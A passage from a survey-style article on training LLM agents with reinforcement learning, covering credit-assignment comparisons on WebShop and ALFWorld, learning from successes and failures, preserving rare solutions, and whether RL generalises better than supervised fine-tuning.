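The baselines differ even more. Several papers quote 56.8% for GRPO on WebShop with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a figure from the GiGPO paper. Chakrabarti and Indurthi instead quote 71.35%, from the paper that introduced a method called GraphGPO. The leads of the newer methods depend heavily on which figure is used:

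| Method | WebShop success | Lead over GRPO at 56.8% | Lead over GRPO at 71.35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 68.5% | +12 points | −3 points |
| BEACON | 75.6% | +19 points | +4 points |
| SCALE | 78.1% | +21 points | +7 points |
| RELACE | 79.4% | +23 points | +8 points |
| GACA | 81.0% | +24 points | +10 points |

Neither column is a controlled comparison, but every lead over GRPO shrinks by more than half when measured against a better-performing GRPO run. GiGPO's ALFWorld score with the same model ranges from 86.1% to 93.3% across papers. The highest score, from an updated version of the training software, exceeds BEACON's 91.4%.

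Liu and colleagues state that all the methods they trained started from the same model and had the same number of attempts. However, their scores for PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and BEACON on ALFWorld and WebShop match those in the BEACON paper to the last digit. Independent runs would almost never match so exactly, so the scores are probably quoted from that paper.

Zhang's audit of 42 credit-assignment papers found similar problems across the field. Forty compared their method with one that gives a whole attempt a single value, and 39 tested what happens without the new credit mechanism. But only 19 reported using the same model, data and budget throughout. Half gave no measure of uncertainty, and only 10 repeated the training itself. The papers aren't a random sample, and missing information doesn't show that a method fails. Zhang considers the experiments' set-ups too different to rank the results,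 and removed an earlier table of reported gains from the survey.

### Two small benchmarks

Most of these results come from ALFWorld and WebShop. ALFWorld has six types of household task, and evaluations typically use 128 attempts, so a score near 95% has a standard error of about two points. Wang and colleagues report that BEACON's lead is greatest on long tasks, where it scores 92.9% and GRPO scores 53.5%. But those figures are identical to the ones they report for one task type, which involves handling two objects, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of task type.

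WebShop attempts usually last at most 15 steps. Chakrabarti and Indurthi also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ALFWorld and WebShop without training it on either. It completed 86.0% of ALFWorld tasks but only 25.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 79.4% on WebShop for a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. The small model has probably learned how this site's search works and which purchases its scoring rule accepts, since it is surely not a better shopper in general.

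Both environments also suit the methods because their observations repeat word for word, which GiGPO and RELACE need, and a simple pattern match can detect progress, which BEACON needs. Software repair has much less exact repetition and much less progress that a pattern match can detect, and it takes several times as many turns.

Step-level credit helped on AppWorld, a harder test, where Qwen3-8B averaged 31.7% with GRPO, 40.1% with GiGPO and 49.1% with SCALE. SeeUPO, which has no critic and optimises whole sequences, scored slightly higher, at 50.4%, but each of its training iterations took much longer.

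### When finer credit makes an agent worse

Several papers that argue for finer credit also report experiments in which it hurt performance. When Wang and colleagues removed the trajectory-level part of BEACON's advantage, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, far below GRPO's 72.8%. Without that part, the agent could earn credit for reaching milestones even when its actions later led to failure. On WebShop, where milestones lead more directly to a purchase, the same change left the score at 67.9%, still above GRPO's.

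Spreading credit across more steps can also hurt performance. BEACON scored 71.8% on ALFWorld, slightly below GRPO, when it gave every action before a milestone the same reward, and 81.2% when it rewarded only the action that reached the milestone. The equal rewards credited wasted steps as well as useful ones.

Small inconsistencies in weighting can lower the success rate considerably. One variant of RELACE applied the hindsight weights to the action being scored but not to the group average it was compared with. Its success rate on WebShop peaked at 60.9%, 13 points below GiGPO without any weights.

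Local estimates also rest on few attempts. Suppose seven of eight attempts in a group take the usual action and three of them pass, while the eighth takes an unusual action and also passes. The average reward is 0.5, so a single success gives the unusual action a credit of +0.50, while the usual action averages −0.07. ECPO (2026), which Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe, shrinks the credit of rarely tried actions and gives less weight to groups in which the same action led to very different results. SCALE's reliability weight serves a similar purpose, and removing it lowered scores by 3.8 points on BFCL-v4 and 3.3 on AppWorld.

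## What an agent can learn from its own successes and failures

Credit assignment divides an attempt's reward among its turns, but developers can skip this step and train on whole successful attempts. They sample several attempts at each task, discard those that fail the success check, fine-tune the model on the rest, and repeat with the new model.

### Fine-tuning on successes

STaR, from 2022, was an early version for reasoning problems. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compare it with later versions in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. The model wrote one answer to each problem, always picking the most probable token, and each round of fine-tuning restarted from the original model. For difficult problems, the developers put the right answer in the prompt and had the model write reasoning that led to it. RAFT, from 2023, samples several answers to each problem at random and keeps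 training the current model.

ReST-EM, also from 2023, is named after expectation–maximisation, a statistical method for problems with a hidden variable, which here is the reasoning. In the terms of *BRiTE* (2025), sampling answers and discarding the wrong ones approximates the distribution of reasoning that leads to a right answer. Fine-tuning then makes that reasoning more likely.

Kruengkrai and Yoshino (2025), in *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*, point out that if the only reward is a 1 at the end, weighting each action's log-probability by the reward that follows it gives the ordinary SFT loss on the agent's own successes. So filtered fine-tuning amounts to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, without a baseline. Omitting the baseline doesn't change the average update on fresh attempts, but it does change the update from a single batch.

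Suppose an agent already solves a task every time, using fix A in half of its attempts and fix B in the other half. With a baseline, a batch of eight successes gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so the model doesn't change. Without a baseline, a batch with five A's and three B's makes A more likely, so the next batch will probably contain more A's than B's too. These changes average out to zero across many possible runs, but within one run they can accumulate until the agent no longer uses B.

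Xiong and colleagues compared several methods on mathematics problems, with four answers per problem. Their variant of RAFT, RAFT++, adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping because RAFT makes several updates from each batch. The scores are averages over three benchmarks.

| Method | Uses failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
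| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, with rewards of +1 and −1 | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++, which discards every failure, scored less than a point below GRPO. It learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, but then it slowed down and GRPO overtook it. By then, RAFT++'s entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, had fallen much further than GRPO's. A model with low entropy keeps producing similar answers and seldom finds a new one to learn from.

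Training on failures can also harm the model. With a reward of −1 and no baseline, a group of four wrong answers lowers the probability of everything the model wrote. Removing such groups improved Llama more than any other single change to REINFORCE, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it doesn't update on them. One of their results is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Subtracting the group's average reward also cancels the update from an all-wrong group, but adding only that step to REINFORCE did not improve the reward.

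### Training on failures

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained some models only on their correct answers and others only on their wrong answers, making those wrong answers less likely. They used 7,500 mathematics problems with eight answers to each. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, success-only training raised pass@1, but pass@k fell below the untrained model's once k exceeded 8. Failure-only training came close to PPO and GRPO on pass@1 and had the best pass@256 of the four methods. With Qwen3-4B, failure-only training scored 94.0% on the MATH test set, against 93.9% for GRPO, while success-only training brought no improvement.

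A model can learn from failures alone because probabilities must add up to 1. When training lowers the score of a token from a wrong answer, it raises each other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, one wrong answer 0.3 and another 0.1. Penalising the wrong answer at 0.3 mostly raises the probability of the right one.

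The same update can backfire on a hard problem. If the right answer has a probability of 0.02 and two wrong answers have 0.3 and 0.68, penalising the one at 0.3 mostly raises the probability of the other wrong answer, and the right answer becomes slightly less likely. This may explain why training on failures helped in one study and hurt in the other. Zhu and colleagues trained models that were already strong at these problems, whereas Xiong and colleagues saw the clearest harm in a model that began at 13%.

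*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. For the DeepChem bug, an attempt that fixes X but not y is a near miss, and comparing it with a successful attempt shows which step was missing.

Kruengkrai and Yoshino studied how an agent can learn from its own failed actions in ALFWorld. They trained GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on 42 expert demonstrations and then let it make 4,000 attempts at household tasks. Even successful attempts can contain failed actions, such as trying to close a table, for which the environment returns "Nothing happens". Deleting these actions from the training data helped little and hindered exploration. They instead kept these actions in the history but gave them zero weight in the loss, so the agent learned what to do after a failed action without learning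 to repeat it.

Kruengkrai and Yoshino also used some of the 1,426 attempts that failed outright. When a failed attempt had the same goal as a successful one, they inserted the actions that differed into the successful record and marked each with the failure message. This produced 2,468 extra training examples without any new interaction. They report significant gains over strong baselines on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. But their method needs an environment that returns a fixed message when an action fails, and a coding agent gets no such message when it edits the wrong file.

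An agent can learn from another agent's failures too. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected a weaker model's successful and failed attempts and merged those that began with the same actions into a tree. They then trained a stronger model to prefer the better branch at points where a branch that did well split from one that did badly. The shared beginning cancels out, so the training signal concentrates on the point where the attempts diverged. In some experiments, the stronger model did better with this training than with fine-tuning on expert demonstrations.

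### A puzzle with a known right answer

Training can reinforce a useful action only after the agent has tried it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often the action has to succeed before training can reinforce it. They studied agents that must decide when to abandon a familiar action. A coding agent faces this choice when a library call fails, since the cause could be a temporary fault or a new version of the library.

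The agent plays a text game in which obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit from a room. Each obstacle has two tools beside it, such as a key and a hammer for the chest. Normally the familiar tool, the key in this case, works 80% of the time and the other never works. For a small share of obstacles the rule has changed, so that the familiar tool never works and the other always does. The game responds to every failure with the same word, "nothing".

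Let v be the share of obstacles with a changed rule. After k failures of the key, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the rule has changed:

belief after k failures = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

With one move left, the hammer wins with probability equal to this belief, and the key wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − belief), so the hammer is the better choice once the belief exceeds 0.44.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wrote all of the training data, so they knew exactly what the agent had learned before reinforcement learning. They trained small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, from random weights on 9 million games. The player in these games chose actions in proportion to its beliefs. For example, if it was 57% sure that the rule had changed, it picked up the hammer 57% of the time. The models learned to do the same. Reinforcement learning then gave them a reward of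 1 for leaving the room within the step limit and 0 otherwise.

| Share of changed rules | Failures so far | Belief | Hammer before RL | Hammer after RL | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

After training, the agents more consistently chose whichever option earned more reward, whether or not it involved the key. Reinforcement could have made them overuse the key, since it usually works and most rewarded games therefore involve it. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting models and the best possible policy.

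### Counting successful groups

The result changed when the hammer was rare in the training data. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the games with ones in which the player kept the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter. They varied the share of games replaced so that the switch after two failures appeared in anywhere from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000 of all training decisions. They then ran reinforcement learning 210 times, with 102,400 attempts per run.

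Agents learned to switch in 21 of 30 runs at 1 in 23, but in none of 90 runs at 1 in 232 or rarer. Training in those 90 runs cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards while the hammer earned almost none.

In 138 of the 210 runs, the agent learned to switch to the alternative tool on none of the nine obstacles tested. It learned to switch on all nine in 53 runs, and on some but not all in only 19. In one run, the agent never tried the alternative tool on a certain obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The agents had evidently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure, but training could strengthen that habit only after enough successes on other obstacles.

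The runs that learned the habit had something in common that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could compute in advance. Let q be the starting model's chance, in one attempt at a given problem, of switching in time and winning. A group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, so

expected successful groups = Σ [1 − (1 − q)^N]

where the sum covers every group in the run and q varies from problem to problem. With about 35 expected successful groups, half of the runs learned to switch. With 10, about one in ten did, and with 80, about nine in ten.

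Counting groups also explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. When the switch was most common, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of four, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. A run with groups of 256 covers only 400 problems. The rule has changed in about 5% of them, so the run should produce at most about 20 successful groups, however many times the hammer succeeds within each. Showing each of the 400 problems eight times produced more groups, and all ten runs then learned to switch.

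Some runs that had seemed hopeless also succeeded with a larger budget. With the switch at 1 in 232 decisions, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made ten runs with four times the original budget and ten with eight times. Fifteen of the 20 learned to switch, and the fitted curve gives 15.1. This match is weaker evidence for the curve than it looks, because they fitted the curve to 400 runs that apparently included these 20. The 15 successes still show that the earlier failures came from too little experience. If the switch were ten times rarer still, the curve implies that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning it.

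Restarting wastes progress. Splitting one budget into eight fresh starts led to success in only 3 of 10 series, compared with 9 of 10 for a single long run. Repeating problems helped more than the number of repeats alone would explain, because the agent becomes more likely to solve a problem as it practises it.

The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. A lower learning rate doubled or tripled the number of groups required, and a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model raised it by about half. In 910 runs with 13 recipes and models of up to 85 million parameters, successful groups always predicted the outcome better than successful attempts or solved problems did. But the researchers tested only variants of GRPO and one kind of decision. They also tried the game on OLMo-3-7B, a model with ordinary pretraining, but it made too many invalid moves to train.

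The rule would also be difficult to apply to a real agent. In such small models, the researchers could calculate q even when it was tiny. The developer of a coding agent would have to estimate it by sampling, and an action that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will probably not succeed in the first thousand.

### New abilities or better odds

These experiments bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. Yang Yue and colleagues started the dispute in 2025 by comparing models before and after training on mathematics. According to *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more likely to produce solutions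 they could already reach.

A model can improve on average while losing the ability to solve some tasks. Suppose it solves one task 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 86% to 50%.

In reply, ProRL reported that prolonged reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve. Its recipe trains the model for much longer, on a broad mix of tasks. A penalty keeps the policy close to an earlier copy of itself, called the reference model, which the recipe periodically resets.

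Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, agrees with Yue and colleagues about ordinary recipes. After 200 updates on mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma took this as a reason to cancel a longer run. But the test had only 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 means the model solved 19 instead of 20. If a model solves a problem once in 64 attempts on average, it will fail all of another 64 about 36% of the time, so losing one problem could easily be chance. Verma calls the result decisive only for this set-up and notes that the ProRL recipe remains untested there.

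Verma also compared the probabilities that the two models gave to 2,048 tokens of mathematical reasoning. Half of the total change fell on 5% of the tokens, mostly where the original model had spread its probability over several options. This fits the view that training shifts probability among options that were already plausible. Part of the pattern follows from how the tokens were chosen, though. Each was the original model's most probable token, and a token with a probability near 1 has little room to rise.

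Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues argue that both sides can be right. Their agents only strengthened old habits below the threshold of successful groups, but above it they acquired a behaviour that the starting models almost never showed. In this debate, "never" usually means "not in the sampled attempts", so the answer depends partly on how rare a behaviour must be in the starting model to count as new.

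### Agents that use tools

Zhai and colleagues repeated the comparison with an agent that can search a small collection of paragraphs. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions with GRPO and another with SFT on expert trajectories for the same questions. Comparison questions need two independent searches, and bridge questions need two in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Mathematics problems without the search tool served as a control. The table shows how many of 100 problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

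| | Untrained | SFT | RL | Only RL solved | Only untrained solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The last row is thin evidence that reinforcement learning expands an agent's abilities, though Zhai and colleagues read it as proof. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time, and even the mathematics control had three gains and three losses. The trained agent also did slightly worse than the untrained one with a single attempt at bridge questions (33.5% against 36.3%), which is surprising because its training rewarded success.

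The evidence for a difference between the RL and SFT agents is stronger. The RL agent could answer nine bridge questions that the SFT agent could not, and the reverse was true of only one. SFT also made the agent's searches less varied. Over 64 attempts at a question, the untrained model used an average of about 40 different search sequences, the RL agent about 46, and the SFT agent only 15.

Zhu and colleagues ran a broader test in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The trained agents outperformed the untrained ones at every k up to 128 on tasks that included writing programs, calling functions and querying databases. The result also held for training with PPO and GiGPO, for two models from other families, and on Terminal-Bench.

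Agents might differ from models that answer in one step because their tasks can be long. An agent that makes each of 30 necessary decisions correctly 70% of the time completes the task about twice in 100,000 attempts, so 128 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the 70% to 90%, at least one of the 128 will almost certainly succeed. On long tasks, making existing abilities more reliable can therefore look like adding a new one.

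The advantage depends on having enough turns. The next table gives pass@8 for the 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO training, with a quarter of the usual turn limit and with the full limit.

| | Quarter of the turns, before | After | All turns, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT (writing and revising programs) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
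| BFCL-v3 (calling functions) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (querying databases) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

The trained model wasn't ahead even on the two coding tasks, where an agent can submit a complete answer on its first turn, so the missing advantage isn't explained by some tasks needing more turns. Zhu and colleagues then varied the turn limit at random during training and told the agent how many turns it had. With a quarter of the turns, agents trained this way beat the untrained model on all four tasks, by 4 to 7 points, and they did at least as well as ordinary GRPO with the full limit.

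### Keeping rare solutions

If training does crowd out rare solutions, group size is one reason. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, consider a task that the agent solves with probability p, partly through a rare kind of solution that has probability r. An update can neglect the rare kind when a group of N attempts contains both successes and failures but no example of it. This happens with probability

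(1 − r)^N − (p − r)^N − (1 − p)^N

The formula takes the chance that no attempt uses the rare solution and subtracts the cases in which all attempts succeed or all fail, since those groups cause no update. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.05, the probability that a group causes an update without including the rare solution is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight, 19% for groups of 32 and 0.1% for groups of 128. It is highest for groups of intermediate size because very small groups often cause no update and very large ones usually include the rare solution. Groups of eight, a common choice, are close to the worst case here.

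Plyusov and colleagues therefore reduce the updates from tasks that the agent already solves often. They multiply every advantage in a group by

(1 − share of successes)^γ

where γ is a constant. With γ = 1, a group with seven successes in eight keeps an eighth of its usual weight, and a group with one success keeps seven eighths. MaxRL also favours difficult tasks, but by dividing by the success rate. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and groups of eight, the new weight raised average pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% with GRPO and from 73.2% to 76.8% with CISPO, without lowering pass@1. It needs no extra attempts. All of these results come from single answers, so its effect on agents that take many turns is unknown.

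Other remedies change the update. The earlier Zhu and Xia study gave failures more weight relative to successes and improved pass@k on three sets of mathematics problems. Xiong and colleagues let a token's probability rise by 28% before clipping, instead of 20%, so that unlikely tokens could gain more probability. This kept RAFT++'s entropy steadier and improved its later training on Llama. Zhai and colleagues had less success rewarding novelty directly. They added a small bonus for retrieving a combination of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had found. With the bonus, the agent correctly answered four bridge questions it had missed without it, but missed three it had answered correctly.

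Diversity can also disappear before reinforcement learning begins. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for 1 to 5.8 passes through 5,000 programming problems, then gave each version the same GRPO training. More fine-tuning raised pass@1 before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7% but lowered the best pass@10 during GRPO from 80.6% to 48.1%. In one run, the most heavily fine-tuned version's pass@1 dropped to 2% by update 200. At that rate, about 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them.

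The size of the effect is uncertain. In a final evaluation with more samples, the two extremes scored much closer together, at 59.7% and 55.3%. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which began with a pass@1 of at least 35%, did about equally well after any amount of fine-tuning. Neither a penalty for drifting from the starting model nor a softer fine-tuning loss restored what the damaged Qwen model had lost. Aphale and Liu recommend measuring a model's entropy before reinforcement learning and again early in the run, instead of simply starting from the version with the highest pass@1.

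## Do the gains carry over to new tasks and environments?

An agent trained with reinforcement learning to repair bugs like the one in DeepChem may later face three kinds of change. The tasks may get harder in the same environment, such as a bug that spans ten files. The rules may change, for example if a developer renames the `submit` command and explains the new name in the instructions. Or the environment may be new, such as a company's customer database. An agent can cope with one of these changes and fail at another. Researchers who disagree about whether reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT have often tested different changes.

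### The claim that SFT memorises

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) began the dispute. It trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a text-and-image model, on two tasks and then changed a rule stated in the prompt. In GeneralPoints, the model combines the numbers on four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through real city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

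Both methods used equal compute and started from the same checkpoint, which had already received some SFT. The table shows the share of equations solved for cards and the share of correct steps for navigation, both under the changed rule.

| | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
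| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The same pattern held when appearance changed. Training only on black cards with reinforcement learning raised success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while the same training with SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

The gains on the card task under the changed rule were small and depended on how much feedback the model received. A checking program commented on each answer, and the model could then try again. With the same compute, reinforcement learning added 0.5 points when the model had one round of checking and 6.0 points when it had ten.

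The starting checkpoint also affected the results. Without any SFT, the original model wrote long, rambling answers, and every reinforcement-learning run on the text version of the card game failed. When SFT had gone on too long, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the changed rule. So the experiment shows that moderate SFT followed by reinforcement learning beats moderate SFT followed by more SFT.

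The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is also suspiciously large. A model that kept answering "northeast" would score close to zero even if it could navigate well.

### Prompts that never change

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every Sokoban training example used the commands up, down, left and right. When the test prompt renamed them 1, 2, 3 and 4, both models' success rates fell to zero.

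Lin and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never varied, so they built "fake environments" in which the prompt gave the new names but the game accepted only the old ones. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%, nearly as many as with the ordinary prompt. Both models could still play Sokoban, but they were not following the new instructions.

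To fix this, the researchers varied the prompts. For each training example, they drew four random words as command names and explained them in the prompt. They also tried demonstrations that included written reasoning as well as the answer. The table shows Qwen's success rates.

| Training | Sokoban, usual commands | Sokoban, numbers as commands | Cards, faces count as 10 | Cards, faces count as 5 | Cards, faces count as 11, 12, 13 |
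|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 61% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 78% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| RL | 90% | 69% | 93% | 80% | 80% |

Varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of renamed commands, but they raised success only from 6% to 7% in the last column, which uses Chu and colleagues' own test rule. This is probably because the training examples contained no number above 10. Adding reasoning raised success to 86%. Qwen solved only 1% of the fake card games, so it wasn't simply applying the old rule. Unvarying prompts therefore explain the Sokoban failures well, but the missing reasoning seems to have mattered more on the card game.

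SFT with both changes beat reinforcement learning in every column, but the comparison favours SFT. The reasoning examples came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning, so SFT benefited indirectly from that training. In Sokoban, the reinforcement-learning run had no outcome reward. The model earned full reward only for matching the expert's next move, so an equally good alternative counted as a mistake. Llama's run reached just 43% with the usual commands, which suggests it had not learned the task properly. For every method, the researchers chose which checkpoint to report by its average score on the tests themselves.

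The result still shows that SFT does not necessarily lead to memorisation. A fine-tuned model can follow changed rules if its training examples require it to read those rules.

### Matching the amount of data

Hou and colleagues raise another objection, that comparisons often give SFT only one demonstration per problem, while reinforcement learning produces several attempts at each. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other benchmarks, in areas such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem raised the average score on those benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did about as well at mathematics but worse on the other benchmarks.

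They then enlarged the SFT dataset to match the reinforcement-learning run more closely:

- About 39,000 examples matched the number of correct answers the run had produced for each problem. This brought SFT close to reinforcement learning on the other benchmarks.
- About 138,000 examples matched the total number of answers, including some 98,000 wrong ones. SFT then equalled or beat reinforcement learning, with the same amount of compute for the gradients.

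It is surprising that training on wrong answers helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of them still contain correct intermediate steps.

Training on answers from the copy of the model that had been through reinforcement learning transferred better than training on answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The best large dataset took 90% of its answers from that copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and training on it beat reinforcement learning. But a developer can't use this method to avoid reinforcement learning, because most of the answers come from a model trained with it.

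To find out why more data helped, the researchers had a language model label the solution methods in the training answers. It found 138 methods, many of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often and more successfully on a broad test of academic subjects.

Hou and colleagues also analyse a one-layer network that learns to answer questions, each with K solution methods. They prove that reinforcement learning makes all K methods about equally likely. SFT generalises to methods that make up at least 1/log K of its training examples, but it is right at most half the time on methods that make up 1/K or less. The proof uses the exact expected reward, so it leaves out the sampling that, as Plyusov and colleagues describe, can make a real run lose rare solutions.

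### How equal the comparisons are

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, compared SFT and PPO for training OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Under changed conditions, SFT succeeded 62% of the time and PPO 77%. Most of the difference came from tests that changed the action side of the task, where SFT succeeded 46% of the time and PPO 82%. Under new visual conditions, the two were nearly equal, at 74% and 76%.

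More demonstrations might not have closed this gap, since an earlier SFT run by other researchers used eight times as many and reached only about 55%. Combining the methods did help. PPO with a temporary penalty for moving away from the SFT model reached 77% after half as many steps in the environment.

| Comparison | Same starting model | Same compute | Same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No. SFT copied fixed demonstrations, while RL used its own attempts and a checker's comments |
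| Lin and colleagues | Nearly. RL began after ten steps of SFT | No | No. The reasoning examples came from another model trained by RL |
| Hou and colleagues | Yes | For the gradients, but not for producing the data | Same number of answers per problem, from different models |
| Poyarkov and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

No study holds the starting point, compute and data all equal, and perhaps none could, because a reinforcement-learning agent produces its own data as it trains. Chu and colleagues have the best controls for starting point and compute, and Hou and colleagues come closest to controlling the data. Together, their results suggest that much of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the data it generates, which are plentiful and close to what the model already writes. Neither study can show how much of the advantage comes from the objective itself.

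Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found a smaller advantage. Their tests require new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that has seen "jump twice" and "turn left" in separate commands must carry out both in one command. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an exact match beat SFT by 0.3 to 6.6 points on all eight tests, for both a Llama and a Qwen model. The reinforcement learning followed a warm-up round of SFT, so these gains measure what it adds to SFT rather than how well it would replace it.

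### Harder tasks in the same environment

Most of this dispute concerns single answers or short games. Xi and colleagues studied agents in five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items in a text game based on Minecraft) and BabyAI (moving around a grid and handling objects). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well the 7-billion-parameter model did on them before this training. The table gives that model's scores on the hard tasks.

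| | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

On WebShop, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60.1 points, or 94% of the gain from training on hard tasks directly. The share was similar on ALFWorld and BabyAI but lower on TextCraft (76%) and SearchQA (64%). An agent has to learn how to use a shopping site's search box and buttons, and it can learn that from easy purchases. Some of the hard tasks may have been hard only because the model had not yet learned to use the site.

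Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, but in their results this order gave the highest overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

Tasks can also become harder by getting longer. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer two questions in one attempt by searching Wikipedia, then tested it with up to sixteen questions. The agent rewrites its notes at every turn and discards most of the earlier history, so its context stays short. The table shows the average number of correct answers per attempt.

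| | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEM1, 7 billion parameters | 0.71 | 1.87 | 1.97 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.73 | 1.55 | 0.57 |

MEM1 still worked on tasks that were too long for the larger model, but its accuracy per question fell from 35% to 12% as tasks got longer. It answered hardly any more questions correctly when given sixteen than when given eight.

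SFT can also do well on harder tasks. On Lin and colleagues' most difficult Sokoban puzzles, which had a larger grid and two boxes, Qwen solved 40% after SFT with reasoning and varied prompts, and 10% after reinforcement learning. But on card problems with five cards instead of four, Llama did better after reinforcement learning (37%) than after SFT (23%).

### New environments

Transfer was much weaker when Xi and colleagues trained an agent in one environment and tested it in the other four. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model:

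| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
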